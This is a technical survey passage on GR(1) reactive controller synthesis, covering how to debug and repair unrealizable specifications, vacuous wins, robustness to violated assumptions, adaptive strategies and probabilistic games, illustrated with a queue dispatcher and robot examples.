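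The way failed actions were handled caused more serious problems. One version used a fairness assumption about retries and a variable that recorded whether a capability had yet to complete. Some of these specifications were realizable, but the synthesized controller could enter a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal.

Conner and colleagues therefore added a program that checks every synthesized strategy before it reaches the robot. The program checks for deadlocks, cycles that prevent the robot from reaching its goal, and violations of the rules for activating capabilities. If it confirms a defect, the software does not build the controller.

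## How are specifications written, debugged and repaired?

First drafts of specifications are often unrealizable. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) wrote the forklift's specification starting from six requirements in plain English. They went through seven versions of the first design, and new features often made the specification unrealizable. The synthesis tool then has no controller to return, so the engineer has nothing to run or inspect.

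### Finding the fault

An engineer can ask the tool for a counterstrategy instead. Like a controller, a counterstrategy is a finite-state machine, but it reads the controller's outputs and sets its inputs. It must obey the environment's transition rules and make every recurrence assumption true infinitely often. It wins if some guarantee stays false from some point on, or if the controller runs out of legal moves. Robert Könighofer, Georg Hofferek and Roderick Bloem showed how to use counterstrategies for debugging, and the tool RATSY computes them for GR(1).

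For the dispatcher without its assumption GF u, the counterstrategy has one state, in which the server is down.

An *unrealizable core* is a set of guarantees that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if we remove any one of them. The dispatcher without GF u has two cores, each with a single guarantee, because neither guarantee can be met if the server stays down. The two queues therefore don't conflict. When a sensible guarantee is unrealizable by itself, an assumption is probably missing.

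Now suppose we restore GF u and add a rule that the dispatcher must switch queues at every step. The specification is unrealizable again, but this time the counterstrategy has to depend on the dispatcher's moves. After a step with queue 2, queue 1 must come next, so the counterstrategy brings the server up. After a step with queue 1, it takes the server down. The server is up infinitely often, as assumed, but never when the dispatcher selects queue 2.

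This specification also has two cores. Each contains the switching rule and one of the two original guarantees, so the switching rule is the most likely fault.

A simple way to find a core is to remove the guarantees one at a time, putting each back only if the specification becomes realizable without it. This takes one realizability check per guarantee and finds one core, but another may remain after an engineer fixes that one. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) criticizes earlier methods for computing only a single core and for being slow.

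Counterstrategies can be too large to read. In the forklift's second design, the lift motor sends an acknowledgment when it finishes lifting or dropping cargo, and each acknowledgment flips a variable that records whether the forklift is loaded. The specification included the assumption that an acknowledgment comes only while the controller is waiting for one. The specification was unrealizable, and the counterstrategy had 3,735 states. The tool generated a program for exploring the counterstrategy, but the program was too big to compile.

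Maoz and Ringert stepped through the counterstrategy by hand and found that the environment was acknowledging the same lift twice in a row. The "waiting" variable changed one step late, so the second acknowledgment was legal, and that acknowledgment flipped "loaded" back to false. They fixed the specification by also forbidding consecutive acknowledgments.

Later tools try to spare engineers this work. In *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*, Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) represent the counterstrategy symbolically and label it with conditions that show how the environment forces a violation. They tested this on 14 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots and on published benchmarks. In most cases the result was much smaller than the ordinary counterstrategy, and it was orders of magnitude faster to compute.

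### Adding the missing assumption

If the fault is a missing assumption, a program can generate a candidate. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute one from the unrealizable specification alone, using its game graph. They first delete a minimal set of the environment's moves, then mark some of the remaining moves as *fair*, which means that if the environment has infinitely many chances to make such a move, it must make it infinitely often.

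Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard. Finding a set from which no move can be dropped is easier, and takes polynomial time when the specification is a single recurrence condition. Chatterjee and colleagues prove, rather than measure experimentally, that the resulting assumption makes the specification realizable and that an environment can satisfy it.

However, a minimal assumption may not be natural. For the dispatcher, it's enough to mark as fair the one move in which the server comes up after a step when it was down and the dispatcher had picked queue 1. The dispatcher can then force the server to come back up by picking queue 1 throughout every outage. But a real server's recovery doesn't depend on which queue the dispatcher picks.

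One of their own examples shows how hard it is to say which assumption is best. A system must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant anything directly after a "cancel" signal or another grant. The environment wins by cancelling at every step. These assumptions all make the specification realizable:

- The environment never cancels. A synthesized system could then ignore the signal altogether.
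- The environment stops cancelling infinitely often, even if there are no requests.
- After each request, the environment eventually stops cancelling or sees a grant.

The last of these assumptions is weaker than the other two, and there are further assumptions that are weaker still in some situations. In some games, no single weakest assumption exists.

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that the assumption computed this way is an automaton, which may have no LTL equivalent and can be hard to understand. Their method produces short GR(1) formulas. It takes an unrealizable specification and the variables the engineer suspects, computes a counterstrategy, looks for simple formulas that are true of all the counterstrategy's runs, and negates them. Each negation is a candidate assumption, because an environment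 that obeys it can't follow the counterstrategy.

For the dispatcher without GF u, this gives:

| True of every run of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption | Meaning of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| FG ¬u | GF u | The server is up infinitely often. |
| F ¬u | G u | The server is never down. |
| F(¬u ∧ X ¬u) | G(¬u → X u) | No outage lasts longer than one step. |

All three make the specification realizable, and GF u restricts the server least. If a candidate doesn't make the specification realizable, the program adds it, computes a new counterstrategy and repeats, up to a depth set by the engineer. It discards any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions, because no environment could satisfy both, which would make the specification trivially realizable.

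Alur and colleagues tested their method on two case studies and found repairs in both. In one, a lift had to visit all three floors infinitely often but could go up only when someone had pressed a button. The environment could therefore win by never pressing one. The program's proposed repairs were to assume that someone presses a button infinitely often, or to assume that every step without a call is followed by a step with one. The second assumption would fail in practice whenever nobody pressed a button for two steps in a row.

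In the other case, they deleted the assumption that the slave is ready infinitely often from a small version of the AMBA arbiter's specification. The program recovered the assumption from a counterstrategy with five states. It also proposed a repair under which master 0 never requests the bus after the first step. Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and the arbiter was a favourable test because a short, correct repair was known to exist.

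The search can also miss a repair. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) developed two algorithms that work on whole sets of states. One derives assumptions from the symbolic counterstrategies described above. It can produce many different repairs but sometimes finds none. The other works directly from the specification and is complete, meaning it finds a repair whenever one exists, but it produces only one. On published benchmarks, Maoz and colleagues found that their algorithms performed and scaled better than earlier ones.

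Nayak (2026) argues in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that existing assumptions often restrict the environment too much. A *permissive* assumption allows every environment behaviour under which a controller could still meet its specification. The assumption of a single fair move for the dispatcher isn't permissive. Suppose every outage lasts two steps, and the dispatcher picks queue 1 and then queue 2 during each. The server then never comes up directly after a "down" step with queue 1, which breaks the assumption even though both queues can still get their turns.

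Nayak's method takes the game as input and computes conditions on groups of moves, called *live groups*. If the game infinitely often reaches a state where one of a group's moves begins, the environment must make at least one of the group's moves infinitely often. Grouping the "up" moves from both of the dispatcher's "down" states makes the condition equivalent to GF u, so the choice of queue no longer matters. Nayak also applied permissive assumptions to robots that work with people, so that a robot asks for help only when it needs it.

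### Repairs that describe no real environment

All these methods can make a specification realizable by assuming something false. The dispatcher that must switch queues at every step is a good test, because the fault there is the switching rule and the assumption GF u is fine. The counterstrategy's runs keep alternating between up and down. Negating what they have in common gives three candidates that are consistent with GF u:

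- The server is never down.
- Once the server is up, it stays up.
- Once the server is down, it stays down. Together with GF u, this means that it never goes down.

Each one makes the specification realizable and assumes that from some point on the server never fails. A program that can only add assumptions cannot propose deleting the switching rule.

Researchers have tried to exclude bad repairs with formal conditions. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) considers *ensurable* assumptions, which the environment can keep whatever the controller does, and *input* assumptions, which don't depend on the outputs. Restricting the search to input assumptions would exclude the assumption that the server's recovery depends on the chosen queue. But "the server is never down" meets both conditions and is still false of real servers.

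Assumptions added to repair a specification are best justified when the "environment" is another component that the engineer is also designing. *Compositional Reactive Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems* (Moarref, 2016) gives the example of two autonomous vehicles that have to cross the same intersection without colliding. The second vehicle's specification is unrealizable because the first might stop in the intersection forever. The program adds the assumption that the first vehicle always eventually leaves, then makes this a requirement on the first vehicle's controller and checks that the controller can guarantee it.

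Nobody can run that check on weather, pedestrians or the corner of a room. In an early version of their forklift specification, Maoz and Ringert assumed that the distance sensor would be clear one step after the forklift turned. They inspected the synthesized controller and were satisfied, but on the real robot the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped.

A weaker assumption was that a turn is *eventually* followed by a clear sensor. This was still too strong, because a single turn obliged the environment to remove the obstacle, so the forklift turned once and then waited for the wall to disappear. In the final version, the environment has to clear the sensors only if the forklift keeps turning or backing up. A realizability check could not have found either mistake, since both specifications were realizable.

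Engineers can also repair a specification by weakening its guarantees, but the weaker version may allow behavior they don't want. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) discusses an arbiter that has to answer every request from two clients but may not grant anything while a signal *a* is off. Because *a* may stay off forever, the arbiter cannot guarantee both. The suggested repair lets each client wait as long as, at every step, *a* is off or the other client has the grant. The repaired specification is realizable, but it also allows an arbiter that grants client 2 whenever *a* is on and never serves client 1.

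AuRUS (Brizzio et al., 2021) uses a genetic algorithm to change both the assumptions and the guarantees of an LTL specification. It could in principle remove the dispatcher's switching rule, but its larger search space also contains more repairs that give up something the engineer wanted. These methods repair the specification at design time, while others change it as the system runs.

### Learning a specification from traces

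Sometimes engineers have no draft specification to repair, but they do have logs of good and bad behaviour. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1MINE, a tool that looks for a GR(1) formula separating the good traces from the bad. Since a log is finite and GR(1) describes infinite behaviour, each trace consists of a beginning and a loop that repeats forever. GF p is true of such a trace if p holds somewhere in the loop.

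GR1MINE keeps the GR(1) form fixed and uses a SAT solver, a program that finds satisfying assignments for Boolean formulas, to find the conditions that complete it. It starts by allowing only a few very short conditions, and relaxes these limits if the solver finds no solution. Every good trace that satisfies the learned assumptions must also satisfy all the learned guarantees, and every bad trace must satisfy the assumptions but violate at least one guarantee.

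Kouteili and colleagues generated 20 good and 20 bad traces, each six steps long, from each of 120 existing specifications. They compared GR1MINE with ATLAS, a tool that learns LTL formulas. With a limit of three minutes per specification, the results were:

| Source of the traces | GR1MINE found a formula | ATLAS found a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60 GR(1) specifications | 60 | 33 |
| 60 specifications from the synthesis competition, outside GR(1) | 38 | 18 |

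All 98 of GR1MINE's formulas were realizable, while 12 of the 51 from ATLAS were not. The unrealizable ones required the controller to control an input. For example, ATLAS learned a formula for a buffer that requires a sender to eventually make a request, which only the sender can ensure. GR1MINE avoids this because it distinguishes inputs from outputs and allows only outputs in its recurrence guarantees.

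These are good results for speed, but they are weak evidence that the tool recovered the right specification. A formula counted as a success if it separated 40 short traces, and many different formulas can do that. The experiment didn't measure how close the learned formulas came to the specifications that produced the traces.

The restriction to outputs also excludes the dispatcher's guarantees, because GF(u ∧ c=1) mentions the input u. Suppose the good traces show both queues getting turns and the bad traces show a dispatcher that always picks the same queue while the server is up. GR1MINE could then learn

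GF u → (GF(c=1) ∧ GF(c=2)).

This formula separates the traces and is realizable. However, a dispatcher that switches queues at every step satisfies it, yet starves one queue if the server is up only at every second step. Adding a bad trace that shows this failure would rule the formula out, but someone would have to see the failure first.

### Translating from English

Language models can also draft a specification from requirements written in English. The main difficulty is that an English sentence often has several formal readings. "Neither queue may starve" might mean that each queue gets infinitely many turns on a working server. It might also mean that every job eventually gets done, in which case the dispatcher may stop serving a queue once it is empty. Both readings are realizable if we assume GF u, so checking realizability doesn't show which one the engineer meant.

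A realizability check catches some translation errors. If the model lists GF u as a guarantee instead of an assumption, the specification becomes unrealizable because the dispatcher doesn't control the server. If the model writes the assumption as G u instead of GF u, the specification stays realizable, so the check misses the error, and the dispatcher no longer has to serve either queue after the first outage.

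A translator's accuracy therefore depends on how one counts errors. Comparing the text of its formula with a reference answer is too strict, since G(r → F g) and GF ¬pending look different but express the same requirement. A program can instead check whether each formula implies the other. This accepts correct paraphrases, but it still depends on how the person who wrote the reference formula read the sentence.

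A serious mistake can also look small in a logical comparison, as with the missing X in the drone specification that Humphrey and colleagues corrected. For synthesis, a fair test of a translation would compare the two specifications' formulas and also the controllers they permit.

### Realizable and still wrong

A realizable specification can still be wrong. Its guarantees may be too weak, as with the learned formula for the dispatcher, or its assumptions may be false, as with the forklift in the corner. Even when every assumption looks reasonable, the controller may be able to make the assumptions fail.

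This happened to the forklift at a station. Maoz and Ringert had assumed that the station sensor doesn't change while the forklift is standing still, and that driving forward eventually takes it away from the station. The synthesized controller drove forward for one step. If it was still at the station, it stopped forever. The sensor then couldn't change, so the environment could never satisfy the assumption that the forklift would leave, and the specification no longer required the controller to deliver anything.

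They found the reason by having the tool label each of the controller's moves with its purpose. The label for stopping gave its purpose as preventing an assumption from holding. They then rewrote the assumption so that it no longer applied if the forklift stopped. That controller had 80 states, but the finished controller for the same design had 3,412, which made manual inspection impractical.

Maoz and Ringert later automated the search for this problem in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*. Their tool computes how a controller could force the environment to break its assumptions and finds a minimal set of assumptions that makes this possible. They ran it on 79 specifications and found the problem was common.

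## What does the controller do when its assumptions fail?

A GR(1) controller has to meet its guarantees only if its assumptions hold. An assumption can fail because the environment breaks it, for example when a server stays down for longer than the engineer expected. The controller can also make an assumption false by its own moves, as the forklift did at the station, and a win of this kind is called *vacuous*.

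### When the environment breaks an assumption

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the specification's implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whatever the controller does, so the controller may behave arbitrarily. It could stop serving planes altogether, even if it could have served most of them on time.

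A synthesis tool may produce a controller that uses this freedom. In another of their examples, an arbiter must grant each of two clients' requests immediately but may never grant both at once, and the specification assumes that the clients never request at the same step. If they do so once, the arbiter may ignore every later request. A tool that looks for a small circuit might produce such an arbiter. Strict realizability doesn't prevent this, because it requires the controller to obey its own rules only until the environment first violates an assumption.

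The controller gains the same freedom when a recurrence assumption fails. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door jams permanently, the robot no longer has to visit any room and may wait at the jammed door for ever.

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized controller:

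| Goal | Meaning | Example with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Meet the guarantees if the assumptions hold. | Serve both queues if the server keeps coming back. |
| Don't be lazy | Meet the guarantees as well as possible even if the assumptions fail. | After an unexpectedly long outage, go back to normal service. |
| Never give up | If no strategy can ensure the guarantees, choose moves that might still meet them. | Keep alternating between the queues even if nothing is known about the server. |
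| Cooperate | Allow or help the environment to meet its assumptions. | Don't keep the server down. |

The implication from assumptions to guarantees secures only correctness.

### When the controller breaks an assumption

Suppose the dispatcher can also choose between light and heavy jobs, and a new output h is true when it sends a heavy one. A heavy job takes the server down at the next step, so the environment has the transition rule h → X ¬u. The rule applies even if the server is already down. The rest of the specification stays the same.

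A dispatcher that sends only light jobs and alternates between the queues still meets this specification, but so does one that sends a heavy job at every step. From the second step on, the server is always down, so GF u is false and the dispatcher wins even though it has served at most one job.

This vacuous win is possible even under strict realizability. The dispatcher has no transition rules to break, and the environment always has a legal move, which is to keep the server down.

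The GR(1) algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two dispatchers. When the server is down, the rule for waiting allows any next state in X, and X includes states with heavy jobs. If the tool settles such choices by choosing simple logic, that criterion doesn't favor light jobs, because "h is always true" is as simple as "h is always false".

A controller can also make its assumptions fail without physically affecting its environment. Bloem and colleagues describe an arbiter whose client is assumed to make infinitely many requests but may not repeat a request until it gets a grant. If the arbiter never grants anything, the client can make only one request, so the assumption fails. Strict realizability rules this out if the arbiter must answer at the next step, because the arbiter would break its own rule before the assumption failed, but not if the arbiter only has to answer eventually.

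Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, found this behaviour in a robot that had to patrol between two places on a 15-by-8 grid it shared with a moving obstacle, such as a person. The specification assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if it stood next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle was in a corner, the robot often trapped it there instead of going to its goal, unless the robot was already very close to the goal.

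The algorithm's nested fixpoints may explain this. The first Y contains the states at the goal and also states where the robot can keep an assumption false forever, so "getting closer" can mean moving toward a position that traps the obstacle.

### Specifications that the controller cannot falsify

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli criticized vacuous wins in 2010. Maoz and Ringert call a specification *well-separated* if the controller can't force the environment to break its assumptions. An engineer can test this by replacing the guarantees with "false" and solving the game again. Since no controller can meet "false", the controller can win the new game only by forcing the environment to break an assumption.

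For the original dispatcher, the environment wins this game by keeping the server up, so the specification is well-separated. With heavy jobs, the game has eight states, one for each combination of u, c and h, and the algorithm adds them to Y in three passes:

1. The first pass adds the states where the server is down and the dispatcher has sent a heavy job. The dispatcher can keep the server down by sending another.
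2. The second pass adds all the other states where the server is down or the dispatcher has sent a heavy job.
3. The third pass adds the states where the server is up and the dispatcher has sent a light job. Whatever the server does next, the dispatcher can send a heavy one.

The controller can therefore falsify GF u from every state.

One repair is to weaken the assumption to GF(u ∨ h), which holds if the server is up infinitely often or the dispatcher sends infinitely many heavy jobs. A dispatcher that sends only heavy jobs now satisfies the assumption but fails its guarantees. To make the assumption false, a dispatcher would have to send only light jobs from some point on while the server stayed down, but it can't force the server to stay down without heavy jobs. The dispatcher that sends only light jobs still wins.

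This repair requires the engineer to find the right exception. Ehlers and colleagues object that a specification can contain many such cases, which are hard to find. Having to list them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

The test can also reject a specification that has a good controller, such as the specification with heavy jobs. In 2013, D'Ippolito and colleagues proposed a similar test, which checks whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong.

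### Leaving the environment a way to comply

A synthesis tool can require more of the controller instead of changing the specification. Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck introduced *environmentally friendly* GR(1) synthesis in 2019. The controller must win the usual game and, after every finite history, leave the environment some way to satisfy all its recurrence assumptions. The dispatcher that sends only heavy jobs fails this test because nothing the environment does can bring the server back.

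The *cooperative* controllers of Ehlers and colleagues must always leave open a continuation in which both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. In practice this is almost the same as requiring a continuation in which the assumptions hold, since a correct controller meets its guarantees whenever they do. The robot on the grid may still corner the obstacle, but only temporarily.

A modified GR(1) algorithm produces a cooperative controller whenever one exists, with the same complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. An earlier method for full LTL also handles other levels of cooperation but takes doubly exponential time.

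Both requirements concern what is possible in the model, which may not be what happens in practice. Suppose the dispatcher repeatedly sends nine heavy jobs and then a light one. In the model, the server can restart after each light job, so the dispatcher passes. But if the real server needs two steps in a row without a heavy job to restart, it will stay down forever.

A cooperative controller also need not do anything useful if the environment breaks an assumption by itself. In terms of the four goals, it is correct and cooperates, but may still be lazy.

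### Limiting the damage

Other methods are meant to reduce laziness, and the simplest is to assume less about the environment. Ufuk Topcu and colleagues weaken the environment's transition rules as far as GR(1) permits without extra outputs, while keeping the specification realizable. The controller then tolerates any environment behavior that the weaker rules allow.

Ehlers and Topcu instead synthesize *k-resilient* controllers. Such a controller meets its guarantees if the environment breaks its transition rules at most k times between periods without violations that are long enough for the controller to recover. When tolerating violations of one rule makes it impossible to tolerate violations of another, the method shows the engineer the best available combinations of tolerated violations.

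Some controllers can continue after a surprise without any new synthesis. Dathathri, Livingston and Murray, in *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies for GR(1)*, study unexpected jumps, in which the environment breaks a transition rule or the system enters a different state from the one the controller chose. The controller can continue if

- it also reaches the new state in some ordinary run, and
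- the jump obeys the controller's own transition rules.

The controller then sets its memory to the value it would have in that ordinary run. If only finitely many jumps occur and the assumptions otherwise hold, it still meets all its guarantees. This works because a recurrence condition depends only on what happens from some point on.

The robot that looks for Waldo can continue from region 4 if someone moves it there from region 1 while it is heading for region 2. The result doesn't cover a move from region 1 to region 3, because the robot's rules forbid that step. For states that no ordinary run reaches, Dathathri and colleagues synthesize extra controllers that start in those states and combine them with the original one.

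*Robust synthesis* allows some violations of the guarantees but limits their number. For transition rules, it counts the steps at which the environment breaks an assumption and the steps at which the controller breaks a guarantee. It then minimizes the worst-case number of guarantee violations per assumption violation.

In the two-client example, each pair of simultaneous requests forces the arbiter to break a rule at that step, since it can't grant both. An arbiter that ignores one of the two requests and then carries on normally has a ratio of 1, which is the best possible. If it instead ignores all later requests, the number of violations has no limit.

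No single step can violate a recurrence condition, so for these conditions Bloem and colleagues describe methods that count how many are violated. Other methods require that if the environment breaks its transition rules only finitely often, the controller also breaks its own only finitely often.

These methods still design for the worst case, so a robust controller may do less than it could in an easier environment. Marco Faella addressed this by comparing strategies. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. Without the assumption GF u, no dispatcher can ensure that both queues get service. But a dispatcher that alternates between the queues when the server is working dominates one that always picks queue 1, because the alternating dispatcher succeeds whenever the server works infinitely often.

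Li and colleagues suggest calling a human operator when the controller might fail. Their controller checks whether the environment is following a counterstrategy, and alerts the operator a set number of steps before a violation could occur. If the environment stops following it, the controller can continue without the operator. This approach suits a car with a driver, but not a system that has to work unattended.

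### Adapting to the assumptions that hold

Bloem and colleagues concluded in 2014 that no existing method met all four goals. Krishna and colleagues show that directly combining robust and environmentally friendly synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, so they leave part of the work until the controller is running.

Suppose the earlier dispatcher, with a separate server for each queue, has to choose a queue before it sees which servers are up. If both servers keep coming back, the dispatcher can win by picking queue 1 until server 1 does a job, then queue 2 until server 2 does one, and so on. It can't safely switch sooner, because an adversary could bring up server 1 whenever the dispatcher picked queue 2, and server 2 whenever it picked queue 1. But if server 2 fails permanently, the dispatcher will pick queue 2 forever and starve queue 1. Krishna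 and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a coin-matching game.

Their method first computes a library of strategies, one for each set of assumptions that might hold. Each strategy meets as many guarantees as possible for its set, while leaving the environment a way to meet all its assumptions. The library for the two servers has four entries, and the entry for "only server 1 keeps coming back" always picks queue 1.

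While the controller is running, a monitor gives each assumption a score w between 0 and 1. It also keeps a decay rate α:

- When the assumption is true, the monitor sets w to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ, which is less than 1.
- When the assumption is false, the monitor multiplies w by 1 − α.

The monitor therefore tolerates longer outages each time a server comes back. With the experimental values (α = 0.5 initially, λ = 0.9), a three-step outage lowers the score to about 0.17 if the server has been up for only one step, but to about 0.83 if it has been up for 20. The score approaches 0 if the server fails permanently, and 1 if it keeps coming back and its outages are bounded in length.

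The controller combines the scores to estimate which set of assumptions holds. For a nonempty set B, it computes

$$x_B = (\text{lowest score in } B) - \max(\text{highest score outside } B,\ \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\ln(3+t)},$$

where t is the number of steps so far. If B contains every assumption, it subtracts only γ. A separate monitor handles the empty set. Each set gets the weight (1 + x_B)/(1 − x_B), and at every step the controller picks a strategy from the library at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

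Krishna and colleagues prove that the controller converges to the right strategy with probability 1 if the environment isn't an adversary. Which assumptions hold infinitely often must not depend on the controller's strategy, as long as that strategy leaves the environment a way to comply. For any fixed strategy, the time between moments when such an assumption is true must also be bounded. Even under these conditions, the controller may make early mistakes that it can't reverse, such as entering a part of the game where it can meet fewer guarantees.

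They compared their tool, Grace, with their own implementation of the direct combination on 12 test cases. Each had two or three assumptions and two or three guarantees, and the game graphs had 12 to 54 vertices. Five of the results were:

| Test case | Assumptions and guarantees | Grace | Direct combination | Average steps to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin matching | 2 and 2 | 6.6 s | 1.4 s | 193 |
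| Lift | 2 and 2 | 6.3 s | 2.4 s | 97 |
| Lift | 3 and 3 | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler | 2 and 2 | 7.0 s | 13.4 s | 124 |
| Scheduler | 3 and 3 | 2,787 s | over an hour | 274 |

The last column shows how long the controller took, over 100 simulated runs, until its probability of choosing the right strategy stayed above 99 percent. Grace was faster on eight of the 12 test cases, mostly the larger ones. But 46 minutes is a long time for a game with at most 54 vertices, and the times exclude translating the specification into an automaton. The simulated environments also all eventually behaved as the proof requires, so the experiments don't show how the controller performs in environments that never do.

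The published formulas can't produce convergence this fast. Suppose server 1 has a score of 1 and server 2 a score of 0. After 1,000 steps, γ is still about 0.14, which gives the right set a weight of about 12.8 and the set of both servers a weight of about 0.75. The right strategy then has a probability of only 94 percent, and reaching 99 percent would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The prototype presumably uses a smaller correction than γ. This doesn't affect the proof, which concerns only the limit.

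### Rewriting the specification after a violation

If the environment breaks a transition rule, the specification was wrong about the environment. Georgescu and colleagues use the log of the violation to produce a new specification, from which a tool can synthesize a new controller. The new specification must be realizable, and its assumptions must allow the logged behaviour. Its assumptions and guarantees may be weaker than the original ones but not stronger.

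The simplest method is to delete the broken assumptions, and then as few guarantees as possible to make the specification realizable again. Suppose the dispatcher's specification assumes that no outage lasts longer than one step, but the log contains a two-step outage. Without this assumption, neither guarantee is realizable, so the method has to delete both, which leaves the new dispatcher with no obligations.

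Georgescu and colleagues weaken formulas instead of deleting them. Their program can change a rule G(A → B) in three ways:

- add a condition to A, so that the rule applies less often;
- add an alternative to B, so that the rule is easier to satisfy;
- replace B with F B, so that B only has to hold eventually.

The last change turns the dispatcher's broken assumption, G(¬u → X u), into a formula equivalent to GF u. Both guarantees can then stay.

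The program first looks for weaker assumptions that allow the logged behaviour and keep the specification realizable. If it finds none, it takes the strongest unrealizable candidate and computes a counterstrategy. It then weakens the guarantees until they permit the behaviour that the counterstrategy forces. It repeats this until the specification is realizable. The process always ends, because in the worst case it can reduce every guarantee to "true".

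One case study is a controller for a mine pump. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If both appear together in a log, repairing the specification by deleting formulas means giving up one of the two rules. The resulting controllers either keep the pump running, even in methane, or never turn it on. A better repair keeps the methane rule and requires the pump to be on when the water is high *and there is no methane*.

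Georgescu and colleagues tested both methods on five case studies. They report that weakening consistently gave better specifications than deletion and found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

Keeping every guarantee is an advantage only if the new assumption is true. A log of a two-step outage shows that the old assumption was false, but it doesn't show that the server will always come back. If the server fails permanently, the new assumption is false too. No finite log can show that a failure is permanent, so the program would have no violation from which to start another repair.

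## How do probabilities enter GR(1) synthesis?

The assumption GF u often leaves out things engineers know about a server. Its logs may show that it is up in 99 percent of steps, or that one replacement in ten fails. An ordinary game can't use such numbers, because the environment may choose any permitted input at every step. If some of these choices are random instead, we can also ask how likely the controller is to meet its specification.

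A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has one player, the controller. In each state the controller chooses an action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *stochastic game* adds an opponent, the environment. Chatterjee and colleagues define it as a graph in which the controller chooses the next state when the game is in some states, the environment chooses it in others, and in the rest it is drawn from a fixed probability distribution.

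The tool *PRISM-games* solves such games. Its models use probabilities to represent noise, failures and delays, and players to represent uncontrollable events and agents that may not cooperate.

The *qualitative* question is whether the controller can meet its specification *almost surely* (with probability 1), whatever the environment does. In *Stochastic Games with Synchronization Objectives*, Doyen describes the *quantitative* question as whether the controller can meet the specification with more than a given probability. The *value* of the game is the highest such probability that the controller can guarantee against the worst environment.

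### Chance in place of an assumption

Suppose the server is up at each step with probability p > 0, independently of everything that has happened before. The probability that it stays down for the next n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so a permanent outage starting at any particular step has probability 0. There are only countably many steps, so the probability that a permanent outage ever starts is also 0.

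GF u therefore holds almost surely, and the engineer can delete it from the specification. The alternating dispatcher now meets

GF(u ∧ c=1) ∧ GF(u ∧ c=2)

almost surely, with no assumption at all. It doesn't win *surely*, which would mean on every possible play, because a server that never comes up is still possible.

A dispatcher that switches queues at every step also wins almost surely. It could starve a queue if an adversary brought the server up only at every second step, but a random server doesn't keep to such a pattern.

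The argument holds for both p = 0.5 and p = 0.000001, but the average wait for a working server is 1/p steps, which is two steps for the first and a million for the second. A probabilistic model can therefore be used to estimate the waiting time, while GF u cannot.

The steps need not be independent, as long as the server comes up with at least some fixed probability ε > 0 at every step, whatever has happened before. Without a fixed lower bound, a positive probability at each step may not be enough. If an ageing server comes up with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it has probability 1/2 of never coming up. A finite MDP can't represent endless ageing of this kind, since each action always has the same probabilities in the same state. An engineer who models the server with a constant p is therefore assuming that it doesn't age this way.

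Besides adding probabilities to the model, the engineer has to remove GF u from the formula. If GF u stays, the dispatcher that keeps the server down with heavy jobs still wins vacuously, now with probability 1. Without GF u, that dispatcher fails, while one that sends only light jobs and alternates still succeeds almost surely.

### Solving for probability 1

The GR(1) algorithm needs a new way of stepping backwards. The operator cox treats chance as an opponent, so cox({(up,1)}) is empty even if the server is almost always up. For almost-sure winning, let Z be the set of states that might still be winning, and Y the set from which the controller can already make progress towards its goal. A state belongs to apre(Z, Y) if

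- for every input that has a positive probability, some output leads into Z, and
- for at least one of these inputs, some output leads into Y.

The controller therefore never risks leaving Z and always has a chance of getting closer to the goal. For the dispatcher's first guarantee, Z starts as the set of all four states, and the first Y is {(up,1)}. From any state, the server may come up, and the dispatcher can then pick queue 1. If the server stays down, the game is still in Z. So apre(Z, Y) contains all four states, and the second pass is enough.

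When chance has replaced every assumption, the winning region is

$$\nu Z.\ \bigcap_{j=1}^{n}\ \mu Y.\ \big[(q_j \cap \mathrm{cox}(Z)) \cup \mathrm{apre}(Z,Y)\big].$$

A chance of progress suffices because the controller can keep trying. Let ε be the smallest positive probability in the game and N the number of states. From any state in Z, the controller reaches its goal within N steps with probability at least εᴺ. If it fails, it is still in Z, so the probability of failing k times in a row is at most (1 − εᴺ)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

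This calculation has two nested fixpoints instead of three, because the controller no longer has to wait for assumptions to be met. If some assumptions about an adversary remain, the calculation keeps the third fixpoint and replaces cox(Y) in the original formula with apre(Z, Y).

The operator checks only whether a probability is positive, not how large it is. This connects random moves with the fair moves used to repair specifications, because if a state recurs for ever, then almost surely every random move from it does too. Chatterjee and colleagues used this connection in the other direction, constructing fairness assumptions with probabilistic games, though they needed only ordinary games for synthesis itself.

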